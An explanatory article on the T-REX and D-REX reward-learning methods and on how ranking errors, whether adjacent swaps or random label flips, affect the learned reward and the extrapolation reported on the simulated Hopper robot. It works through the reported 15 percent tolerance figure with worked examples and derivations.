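# How many ranking errors T-REX, D-REX and related reward-learning methods tolerate

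## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) teaches a software agent a task from poor attempts at it, ranked from worst to best. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning techniques that infer a goal from observed behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) and used it to train agents that outperformed every attempt in their training data. Later that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum presented Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), a variant that produces its own ranking, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). Researchers still compare new methods with both, as in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026).

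Both methods rely on rankings, which can contain mistakes. A person comparing two videos of mediocre play may pick the wrong one, and an automatic rule may rank attempts in the wrong order. These mistakes matter in practice to the extent that they affect the trained agent's behaviour.

### States, rewards and returns

Hopper is a standard test task in which a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot has to hop forward without falling over. According to the task's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot's state at each step consists of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the body parts, the speeds at which these change, and the forward speed. The controlling program then outputs an action, which consists of three torques, one for each joint. A policy is the rule that maps each state to probabilities over actions.

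The simulator computes a reward after each step. In Hopper, the reward is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. A full attempt lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. In that time, a hopper that balanced on the spot would collect about 1,000 points, and one that moved at a steady two metres per second would collect about 3,000. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to increase its return.

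A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, and sometimes actions, from one attempt. A demonstration is a trajectory that a learner receives as an example.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one down. Hopper is useful for experiments because it has a reward that researchers can withhold during learning and then use to evaluate the result. The "true return" of a trajectory is calculated with this reward, while the "predicted return" is calculated with the reward the method learned.

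### Why imitation normally stops at the demonstrator

The simplest way to learn without a reward is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each state. Even a perfect clone performs only as well as the demonstrator. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning first searches for a reward under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal and then optimises it, so the resulting policy also ends up at the demonstrator's level.

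*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this cap for models that imitate several experts at once. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the average of the experts' choice probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts', which cannot exceed that of the best expert. The proof covers single predictions, whereas a robot's policy makes a thousand linked ones, but the intuition carries over.

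A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at around 1,500 when it almost always took its most probable move. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, which removes blunders that differ from player to player. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways a model can outperform its sources. It can learn different subjects from different sources, or combine facts that no single source has in full. All three ways require varied sources, which a single demonstrator with the same faults in every attempt does not provide.

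A ranking adds information about the direction of improvement. Suppose a learner is given three hopper demonstrations, ranked by distance, that cover one, two and three metres. A reward proportional to forward speed fits this ranking, and the behaviour that scores highest under that reward is faster than anything in the data. The ranking also rules out some useless rewards. A reward of zero in every state trivially satisfies the conventional criterion because it makes any demonstration optimal, but it cannot account for one demonstration ranking above another.

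### The T-REX procedure

T-REX starts from demonstrations ranked by quality. It needs only their states and the ranking, not the actions or any scores. The hardest Hopper setting tested by Brown and colleagues used nine trajectories from an agent early in training. These form 36 pairs (n demonstrations give n(n − 1)/2), and for each pair the ranking determines which trajectory counts as better.

Thirty-six comparisons are few for training a neural network, so T-REX creates more by comparing parts of the demonstrations. It picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a short snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, even though a good demonstration can contain bad parts. For Hopper, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets.

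A neural network then assigns a number, the learned reward, to each state. Adding up these numbers over a snippet gives its predicted return, R. From the two predicted returns T-REX computes the probability that the snippet labelled better really is better:

P = exp(R(better)) / [exp(R(worse)) + exp(R(better))]

The ranking loss for a pair is −ln P, and the total loss is the sum over all pairs. Training adjusts the network to reduce this total, which pushes the predicted return of the higher-ranked snippet in each pair above that of the lower-ranked one.

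If the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse snippet in a pair and 3 for the better one, then P = e³/(e² + e³), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Widening the gap to three points would raise P to 0.95 and cut the loss to 0.05. But if the ranking has the two demonstrations in the wrong order, the snippet with the return of 2 is labelled better, so P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training can reduce this loss only by raising the worse snippet's predicted return relative to the better one's.

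P depends only on the difference between the returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the same formula to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They compared it with the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952, and *PrefMoE* (2026) still starts from the same loss. As danieltakeshi explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, the formula turns reward learning into ordinary classification with two classes, "first is better" and "second is better". The robot does not have to move while the reward is being learned.

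In the last step, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random pairs, rescaled and averaged their outputs, then added the simulator's usual penalty for large torques. They checked that this penalty alone did not produce forward movement.

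With a correct ranking, T-REX far outperformed its demonstrations on Hopper. Its policy travelled 15.13 metres on average, compared with 3.70 metres for the best of the nine demonstrations and 15.94 metres for a policy trained on the true reward. A separate implementation in the DI-engine software library also outperformed its demonstrations on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The library's *TREX* documentation page reports a score of 200 from demonstrations that scored no better than about −50.

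D-REX differs from T-REX only in where the ranking comes from. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random action mixed in, and ranks trajectories with less randomness higher.

### Two meanings of "better than the demonstrator"

The D-REX paper distinguishes between extrapolating beyond the demonstrator and extrapolating beyond the best demonstration. A policy does the first if its expected true return exceeds the average true return of the demonstrations, and the second if it exceeds the highest true return among them. In the paper's experiments on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the demonstrations averaged 524 points and the best scored 720. Plain behavioural cloning scored 530, so it extrapolated beyond the demonstrator but not beyond the best demonstration. From here on, "extrapolation" without qualification means beating the best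 demonstration.

The theory that Brown and colleagues offer for D-REX concerns the average. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, and it guarantees a return above the demonstrations' average if the following inequality holds:

optimal return − average demonstration return > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour departs from the optimal policy's, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inequality therefore holds only if the demonstrator is bad enough and the learned reward is accurate enough. The accuracy requirement is severe because a γ of 0.99 multiplies the error by 200 and, as danieltakeshi points out, one large error in one state may be enough to break the inequality. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,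 so a method can still succeed when the condition isn't met. It is of little help with faulty rankings, because it takes the reward error as given and doesn't show how to calculate that error from the number of wrongly ranked pairs.

Outperforming the demonstrations is also a more modest aim than recovering the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) constructed cases in which a reward estimated from rankings stays wrong by a fixed amount, in that the truly optimal behaviour always scores below the maximum under the learned reward. The same demonstrations, with a bound on how bad each one is, would have determined the reward almost exactly. A T-REX reward can therefore be wrong in important ways and still produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrations.

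### What one reversed pair can do

A constructed example shows how a ranking error affects the learned reward. As in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), the predicted return of a trajectory is simplified to a weighted sum of its features. The two features here are metres travelled and seconds spent upright, and the true reward increases with both. Trajectory A covers one metre and stays upright for two seconds, B covers three metres and stays upright for two seconds, and C covers three metres and stays upright for five seconds. The true order from worst to best is A, B, C.

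| Trajectory | Metres | Seconds upright | Return if order is A, B, C (+3 per metre, +1 per second) | Return if order is A, C, B (+3 per metre, −1 per second) | Return if order is B, A, C (−1 per metre, +1 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Many other weights would reproduce each order in the table, but they would all have the same signs as those shown. B and C differ only in time upright, so if the ranking wrongly puts B above C, any weights that fit it must penalise staying upright. A and B differ only in distance, so reversing that pair forces a penalty on moving forward. In both cases one of the three pairs is wrong, but the learned reward still fits the ranking perfectly, so a low ranking loss does not reveal the error.

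Both mistakes involve the same share of wrong pairs, but only the second prevents extrapolation. With +3 per metre and −1 per second upright, a hopper that moves faster than a third of a metre per second still gains by continuing, so reinforcement learning will produce a fast runner that easily beats C. With −1 per metre, a hopper does best by staying upright and drifting backwards.

### The failure point

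The pair error rate is the fraction of trajectory pairs whose given order contradicts their true returns. Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so each wrong pair raises the rate by about 2.8 percentage points. The failure point is the pair error rate at which the trained policy no longer beats the best demonstration.

A policy's performance can drop well before it reaches the failure point. On the Hopper figures above, ranking errors could cut a policy's distance by three quarters and it would still match the best demonstration. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Brown and colleagues gave T-REX a correct ranking of demonstrations, the best of which travelled 54.64 metres, but the resulting policy travelled only 7.34 metres. Such a task has no failure point, because the method fails even when every pair is ranked correctly.

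In Hopper, a policy that beats its best demonstration is weak evidence that the ranking was informative, because a method that uses no ranking also did this. Brown and colleagues also ran Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. The best demonstration reached 3.70 metres, and the GAIL policy travelled 8.09 metres. A T-REX policy whose distance fell from 15 metres to 6 would still count as extrapolating, even though it would do worse than GAIL.

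Brown and colleagues deliberately added errors to the Hopper ranking to see how many pairs could be wrong before the trained policy stopped beating the best demonstration. They judged T-REX "relatively robust" up to about 15 percent wrong pairs.

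## Swapping demonstrations on Hopper: the 15 percent result

The 15 percent figure is the share of demonstration pairs ranked in the wrong order. With nine demonstrations, that is five or six of the 36 pairs. Brown and colleagues created these errors by starting from the correct order and randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations. The method matters because five wrong pairs can fall in different places in a ranking, and errors in some places do more damage than in others.

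### Adjacent swaps

If the demonstrations are numbered 1 to 9 from worst to best, swapping 4 and 5 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9. One of the 36 pairs is now wrong, which is a pair error rate of 2.8 percent. The other pairs keep their order because no demonstration lies between 4 and 5. Swapping a different pair of neighbours next would make a second pair wrong, while swapping 4 and 5 again would restore the correct order.

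Each swap adds or removes exactly one wrong pair, so five swaps can leave one, three or five wrong pairs, and six can leave none. The more errors a ranking already contains, the more often a new swap corrects an existing error. If each swap picks one of the eight pairs of neighbours at random, two swaps leave 1.75 wrong pairs on average and three leave about 2.4. It takes about ten swaps to reach an average of five. These averages follow from the procedure and are not given in the paper.

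Because swaps can cancel each other out, Brown and colleagues measured the noise after swapping. They recorded the fraction of pairs that were still in the true order and called it total order correctness. It equals one minus the pair error rate.

Another common measure for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If e is the pair error rate, tau equals 1 − 2e.

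| Wrong pairs out of 36 | Pair error rate | Total-order correctness | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 13.9% | 86.1% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| 18 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 36 | 100% | 0% | −1 |

No single ranking of nine demonstrations has an error rate of exactly 15 percent, because that would take 5.4 wrong pairs.

A complete shuffle gets 50 percent of pairs wrong on average, since each pair is equally likely to end up in either order. Only an exact reversal gets every pair wrong, and a reversed ranking contains as much information as a correct one for anyone who knows it is reversed. The useful scale for ranking noise therefore runs from 0 to 50 percent, and 15 percent is three tenths of the way along it. A ranking with that much noise is still far better than chance. Of the 362,880 possible orders of nine demonstrations,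 only 2,298, or 0.6 percent, have six or fewer wrong pairs.

### Which pairs the swaps affect

Adjacent swaps mostly reverse pairs of demonstrations that are close together in the true order. After ten random swaps, about a third of neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order on average, compared with about one in twenty pairs four places apart. Roughly four fifths of the wrong pairs are one or two places apart.

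The number of wrong pairs also limits how far apart two reversed demonstrations can be. If a ranking places demonstration 1, the worst, above demonstration 9, the best, then each of the seven demonstrations between them must be in the wrong order relative to at least one of them. Counting the reversed pair itself, the ranking has at least eight wrong pairs. Likewise, reversing two demonstrations that are seven places apart takes at least seven wrong pairs. A ranking with five or six wrong pairs therefore always places the worst demonstration below the best.

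On Hopper, demonstrations next to each other in the ranking were probably similar in quality. If the other eight travelled between zero and the best one's 3.70 metres, neighbours differed by less than half a metre on average. Swapping two such demonstrations gives the learner little false information about good hopping. But the gaps may have been uneven, and a swap across a large one would be more serious.

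Rankings with the same number of wrong pairs can also differ considerably. There are 628 orders of nine demonstrations with exactly five wrong pairs. One of them is 1, 2, 3, 9, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, which places the best demonstration below five worse ones. Another is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 9, 7, 8, which moves no demonstration more than two places and still runs roughly from worst to best. Both have a tau of 0.72. The order with the misplaced 9 looks much more dangerous for a method that has to extrapolate past the best demonstration, because the learned reward has to score the best available behaviour below mediocre behaviour. Random adjacent swaps rarely produce this order, since the same demonstration would have to move down five times.

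### Independent flips

Many later experiments instead add noise by reversing each pair's label independently with a fixed probability p. These uniform flips have the same expected error rate as a swapped ranking with a fraction p of wrong pairs, but they produce a different kind of data.

Flips are as likely to mislabel the worst and best demonstrations as two nearly equal ones. Three of the 36 pairs on Hopper are seven or eight places apart in the ranking, and flips at 15 percent have a 39 percent chance of reversing at least one of them. Swaps that leave six or fewer wrong pairs cannot reverse any of these three.

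Flips can also contradict one another. Take three demonstrations A, B and C, with A the worst and C the best. The labels form a cycle if they put B above A, C above B and A above C. This happens when the flips reverse only the label on A and C, which has probability p(1 − p)². The labels form a cycle in the opposite direction when the flips reverse the other two labels and leave A and C alone, which has probability p²(1 − p). The total is

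p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.15, each group of three demonstrations has a 12.75 percent chance of forming a cycle. Nine demonstrations contain 84 such groups, so about 11 form cycles on average. Flips at this rate leave all 36 labels consistent with a single order only about 1.3 percent of the time.

No reward can satisfy a cycle in which B ranks above A, C above B, and A above C, because the predicted return of A would have to be both lower and higher than that of C. However long training continues, the network's best fit is a compromise that contradicts some of the labels. Swapping demonstrations in a ranking never creates a cycle. The order is partly wrong but still consistent, so a sufficiently flexible network can fit it exactly, including the mistakes.

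It is therefore hard to say which type of noise is worse at the same error rate. Flips corrupt the pairs that differ most in quality, but the surrounding correct labels contradict them, whereas swaps mostly corrupt pairs that differ little, and these errors can't be detected from the labels. The number of flips also varies more. At a nominal 15 percent on 36 pairs, there are usually between three and eight. A tolerance measured with one type of noise does not apply to the other.

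### The experiment

To obtain demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained a hopper on the true reward for 500 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization. They saved the policy every five steps and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 simulation steps from each saved policy. They ranked the trajectories by true return and kept the nine worst, a set they call stage 1. They tested swaps only on this set.

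The correct order was thus known exactly, so errors could be counted. The demonstrations were also unusually orderly, because all nine came from the same learner on the same training run and differed largely in how well the hopper had learned to move. The swap test did not examine demonstrations from nine people with different styles. Those would have had more irrelevant differences, and a wrong label could have led the reward network to reward one of them.

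T-REX trained on 5,000 snippet pairs labelled from the faulty ranking. There were 36 pairs of demonstrations, each supplying about 139 snippet pairs, so a single swap reversed about 139 labels and five wrong pairs reversed nearly 700. These errors were systematic. Every snippet pair drawn from two wrongly ordered demonstrations had its label reversed, so drawing more snippets from the same ranking would not have corrected the error.

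The networks were large enough to learn such errors. Each had three layers of 256 units, or about 135,000 parameters, for a state described by eleven numbers. Each network trained for 10,000 updates on 64 snippet pairs at a time, so it saw each of its 5,000 pairs about 128 times. Averaging five networks can cancel errors caused by the chance selection of snippets, but not ranking errors, because all five networks learn from the same ranking.

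The added penalty for large torques is part of Hopper's true reward and does not depend on the ranking, so it stayed correct at every noise level. This small component did not produce forward movement by itself, but a method without it could be more fragile.

Brown and colleagues measured the outcome as the distance travelled and averaged nine runs at each noise level. With a correct ranking, the average was 15.13 metres, close to the 15.94 metres achieved with the true reward, so ranking errors could reduce the distance much more than they could increase it.

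Performance fell gradually as the share of wrong pairs rose, which Brown and colleagues call "graceful degradation". They plot the results with 95 percent confidence intervals but give no table of distances by noise level. They do not state in the text how far the policy travelled when 15 percent of pairs were wrong, or whether performance ever fell to the best demonstration's 3.70 metres.

### Why 15 percent is not the failure point

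Brown and colleagues call T-REX "relatively robust" with up to around 15 percent of pairs ranked wrongly, but they do not report a failure point. If the policy at that level still travelled much further than 3.70 metres, the failure point in this setting is above 15 percent, though how far above is unknown.

"Relatively robust" could also describe a noticeable loss. With a correct ranking, the distances had a standard deviation of 3.21 metres. If nine runs at another noise level varied as much, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 2.5 metres on either side of the average, and two noise levels would have to differ by about three metres to be clearly distinguishable. The experiment would therefore not reliably detect a loss of a fifth of the distance. These figures are approximate because the standard deviation comes from 25 trials of only five separately trained policies.

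The paper also doesn't specify whether each of the nine runs used a freshly swapped ranking. If it did, the average at each level covers a small sample of the many possible rankings with that number of errors. If the runs shared a ranking, the confidence intervals reflect variation between training runs but not between rankings, which could be larger.

Stage 1 on Hopper was also a favourable test of robustness, because the policy started far ahead of the best demonstration. This lead was unusually wide, as the distances that Brown and colleagues report for all their robot tasks show. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

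| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration (metres) | T-REX with correct ranking (metres) | Loss that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 76% |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 47% |
| Hopper | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 50% |
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 27% |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 37% |
| Ant | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 68% |
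| Ant | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | no lead |

Of the eight settings, the swap test used the one where the policy beat the best demonstration by the widest margin. On HalfCheetah with twelve demonstrations, noise that reduced the policy's distance by a third would push it below the best demonstration. The same proportional loss on Hopper with nine demonstrations would leave the policy at about 10 metres, still well ahead of the best demonstration. Nobody has shown that the same share of wrong pairs reduces distance by the same share on different robots, so these figures do not predict failure points. They suggest that tolerance on other tasks could be much lower even if the learned reward deteriorated at the same rate.

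The table also shows that results can vary with the choice of demonstrations even when the ranking is perfect. On Hopper, T-REX travelled about five metres less with the twelve worst demonstrations than with the nine worst, although the larger set contained better examples. Changing the demonstrations can therefore affect results as much as considerable ranking noise, but the swap test used only one set of demonstrations.

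Distance also differs slightly from true return, because Hopper's reward includes points for time spent upright. A demonstration of 3.70 metres earns about 460 points for movement and up to 1,000 for staying upright. A policy that covered six metres but fell halfway through the attempt would earn about 750 points for movement and 500 for staying upright, so it would beat the demonstration on distance but might have a lower true return. This makes no difference at 15 metres, where movement alone earns nearly 1,900 points. It could matter near the failure point, so even a curve that reached 3.70 metres would locate that point only approximately.

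### What later work has done with the result

No independent repeat of the adjacent-swap experiment appears to have been published. Brown presented the same Hopper curve and 15 percent figure in a 2020 doctoral dissertation, but added no tasks or runs. The 2019 paper also reports Atari results with crowdsourced rankings, but the workers judged each pair of videos separately, so the errors were neither adjacent swaps nor uniform flips.

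The DI-engine documentation nevertheless lists robustness to around 15 percent pairwise errors as a feature of T-REX, without mentioning that the number comes from one robot and nine demonstrations. A user with a different task could easily assume that the same tolerance applies, but the evidence does not support that.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) contains an experiment similar to the swap test, but not a replication of it. The paper cites the T-REX noise experiment as its model, but flips the labels on a chosen percentage of trajectory snippets at random, so the errors are scattered across the training data instead of following from one wrong order. The method it tests, RANK-PAL, learns from both preferences and observations of an expert doing the task well, whereas T-REX has only the ranked demonstrations.

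On Door, a simulated manipulation task, RANK-PAL reached near-expert behaviour with up to 60 percent noise. Comparing this figure with T-REX's 15 percent is misleading, because the expert observations must have supplied most of the useful information with 60 percent noise. If 60 percent of the labels are reversed, more are wrong than right, and a learner that relied on them alone would tend to learn worse behaviour.

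In the same paper's tests, T-REX could not solve two manipulation tasks, Door and Pen, when given 10, 20 or 50 preferences between suboptimal attempts. The tests varied the number of preferences and did not add noise. Like Ant with 40 demonstrations, these tasks have no failure point for T-REX.

Brown and colleagues released their code, so extending the Hopper curve would be straightforward. A test could locate the failure point by adding swaps until the error rate nears 50 percent, drawing a new faulty ranking for each run, and reporting both true returns and distances. Running uniform flips on the same nine demonstrations would then show whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

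## Why the ranking loss can absorb some wrong pairs

On Hopper, the trained policy got worse only gradually as wrong labels accumulated, even though each one pushed the reward network in the wrong direction. The ranking loss partly explains this. If errors are random and each pair of demonstrations has many labels, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at any error rate below 50 percent, so the fitted returns keep the right order. However, T-REX has only one label for each pair, and real errors are seldom random.

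### What random flips do to the fitted returns

Suppose many people compare the same two snippets, and a fraction q of them would choose the first if nobody made a mistake. Let u be the gap between the predicted returns, first minus second. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into a probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) that the first snippet is better, and the average ranking loss is

−q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

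The slope of this loss with respect to u is P − q, so the loss is lowest where P = q, which gives u = ln(q/(1 − q)). In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same minimum for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network.

With uniform flips at rate p, a label favours the first snippet in two cases: a vote for it survives, with probability (1 − p)q, or a flip turns round a vote against it, with probability p(1 − q). Adding the two gives the new fraction:

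q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes flips with the same mixture. Training on flipped labels fits the preference probability after flips, q′, instead of the original probability, q. Since q′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½), the snippet most people prefer still gets most of the labels when the flip probability p is below one half. At one half, both snippets get equal shares of the labels, and above one half the order reverses.

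The gaps shrink even though the order survives:

| Share choosing the better snippet without flips | Best gap, no flips | Best gap, 15% flips | Best gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.73 | 0.41 |

The bottom row covers clear-cut pairs, where the best gap is ln((1 − p)/p). Without flips, the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Flips limit the gap because a very wide one adds too much loss for each wrong label. Adjacent swaps set no such limit, so a flexible network can widen the gaps indefinitely, including those for pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

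The table treats each pair separately, but the gaps in return between trajectories are linked. If A, B and C are in ascending order, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The three gaps therefore cannot all be 1.73, even if each pair has 15 percent wrong labels. The loss is lowest when the gaps are about 1.25 between neighbours and 2.49 between A and C, which still puts the three in the right order.

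### When smaller gaps matter

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is best, so uniform shrinkage is harmless in itself. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation before training the policy, which restores the scale. On Atari they passed the output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the outputs lie near zero, the policy receives about half a point for every step the game lasts, and differences between states are small by comparison. This follows from the formula and is not a measured effect.

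Rescaling also magnifies random errors in the learned reward, which do not shrink along with the gaps. For a corrected version of DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2p). This factor is 1.4 when 15 percent of labels are flipped and 5 when 40 percent are, so noisier labels require more comparisons. Learning can still work with enough comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the trend found with clean labels persisted when 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels were wrong.

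The shrinkage is not quite uniform, because flips compress large gaps more than small ones. Whether this matters depends on the task. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward only needs to put answers in the right order, because picking the best of several answers depends only on their order. A robot collects reward over many steps, so ordering individual states correctly is not enough. Suppose one route earns 10 points in one state and none in the next, while another earns 4 in each. The first route is better, by 10 to 8. If the learned reward compresses the 10 to 6, the states keep their order but the second route scores higher, by 8 to 6.

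### One label for each pair

The derivation assumes many independent labels for each comparison. In T-REX, all snippet pairs from the same two demonstrations share one label, so only labels on other pairs of demonstrations can correct a wrong one.

A simplified version of T-REX, with one free score per demonstration instead of a neural network, shows how the ranking loss can absorb a wrong pair. When every demonstration is compared with every other once, the loss orders them by the number of comparisons they win. If nine demonstrations are ranked correctly, the best wins eight comparisons and the worst wins none. If one wrong label then puts the worst above the best, the best drops to seven wins and ties with the second best, while the worst rises to one win and ties with the second worst. The rest of the order does not change, and the other labels, which conflict with the wrong one, largely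 cancel its effect.

If the flipped label is instead the one comparing demonstrations 4 and 5, the two exchange win counts and their order reverses. No other label contradicts this error, so the fitted scores reproduce it. The ranking loss therefore corrects an error only where other comparisons contradict it. The uncorrected errors in this example are between neighbours, which often differ little in quality.

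A neural network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can memorise a wrong label without disturbing the others, so the errors no longer average out. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the learned reward could overfit the rankings, but suggested that the many constraints between pairs help to prevent it. However, *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass through the data. The developers therefore split training into two stages and made only one pass over the roughly four million examples in the first. The Hopper networks were trained on each snippet pair about 128 times, but they were far smaller than a language model, so the comparison shows only that memorisation is a plausible risk.

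### What a simple reward has to give up

A reward with few adjustable weights cannot fit individual errors separately, but its weights have to be a compromise between the labels. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with five items, whose feature values run from 0 to 4, and a reward equal to a single weight times the feature. Four labels correctly rank the higher-valued of two neighbouring items first, while a fifth wrongly ranks item 2 above item 4.

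Under the ranking loss, the wrong label pulled the weight down with a strength of about 1.5 throughout training, while each correct label pulled it up with a strength of only 0.3 to 0.4. These pulls balance at a weight of about 0.53, which is positive and so puts all five items in the right order. Muslimani and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a failure of the ranking loss, because the weight hardly grew.

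A different wrong label would have done more damage, even with one label in five still wrong. If it had placed item 0 above item 4, the loss would be lowest at a weight of exactly zero, and the reward would contain no information. With a single weight, a wrong label affects the weight more when the two items are further apart, whereas flipping the best and worst was nearly harmless with one free score per demonstration. The damage therefore depends on the reward model as well as on the pair. A T-REX network lies somewhere between these extremes.

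### Scattered and concentrated errors

Errors can also be concentrated on one aspect of the task. Suppose a reward for a hopper has two weights, one per metre travelled and one per second spent upright, and there are 100 comparisons between trajectories. In 80 of the pairs, one trajectory goes a metre further and the upright times are equal. In the other 20, one stays upright a second longer and the distances are equal. More of either is better, so both weights should be positive. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 labels are wrong.

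| Errors | Wrong labels among 80 distance pairs | Wrong labels among 20 upright pairs | Fitted weight per metre | Fitted weight per second upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 12 | 3 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Concentrated | 3 | 12 | +3.25 | −0.41 |

Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong labels in its group. Scattered errors leave 85 percent of the labels correct in both groups, so both weights equal the cap for 15 percent noise and stay in the right proportion. Concentrated errors leave only 8 of the 20 upright labels correct, so that weight is negative and the reward penalises staying upright. More data with the same pattern of errors would only make the wrong sign more certain.

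As in the earlier example with three trajectories, the resulting policy might still run fast. If the two features swapped roles, the same 15 errors would make the learned reward penalize distance, which would prevent extrapolation. A feature that decides only a few comparisons is the most vulnerable to wrong labels. If four pairs in 100 depended on it, an overall error rate of 3 percent could reverse its weight, because all three wrong labels could fall on those four pairs.

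Concentrated errors arise when raters share a misconception, such as mistaking a dramatic forward fall for speed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models these errors by making the probability of a flipped label depend on the content of the pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *CleanRM* (2026) analyse a similar problem for language-model rewards that score one answer at a time. In both, the expected loss on an answer splits into a part for the true label and a part for the wrong label. Where errors are frequent, the part for the wrong label dominates and the model learns the error.

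Some systematic errors are less harmful, such as those of a rater who leans towards the left-hand video and so errs more often when the better one is on the right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such one-sided noise has the same effect on the average loss as uniform flips at the average error rate. In the paper's example, the first option is better in 80 percent of pairs. The rater never errs on those and errs half the time on the rest, which is equivalent to 10 percent uniform flips. The result holds because exchanging the two options reverses both the label and the gap. It does not extend to a rater who misjudges what the videos show.

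### Losses built for wrong labels

If the flip rate p is known, the loss can correct for it. Chowdhury and colleagues take 1 − p times the loss for the label as given, subtract p times the loss for the reversed label, and divide by 1 − 2p. For a gap of one point, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the gap and 1.31 if it does not. At 15 percent flips, the corrected values are 0.10 and 1.53. Averaged over 85 percent correct and 15 percent wrong labels, the corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label. But someone who ranks demonstrations by eye rarely knows the flip rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data.

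Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know the rate by using a symmetric loss, one whose values for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant K. If L is a reward's average loss on clean labels, then its average loss with flips is

(1 − p)L + p(K − L) = (1 − 2p)L + pK

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels of a pair add up to the same constant at every reward gap. With a symmetric loss, if each label is flipped with the same probability p below one half, the reward with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones. This holds even for a simple reward model that cannot fit every pair. The ranking loss is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.63 at a gap of one point and 3.10 at a gap of three. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the gap in the direction of the label, is symmetric. It levels off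 at 1 however badly a prediction contradicts its label.

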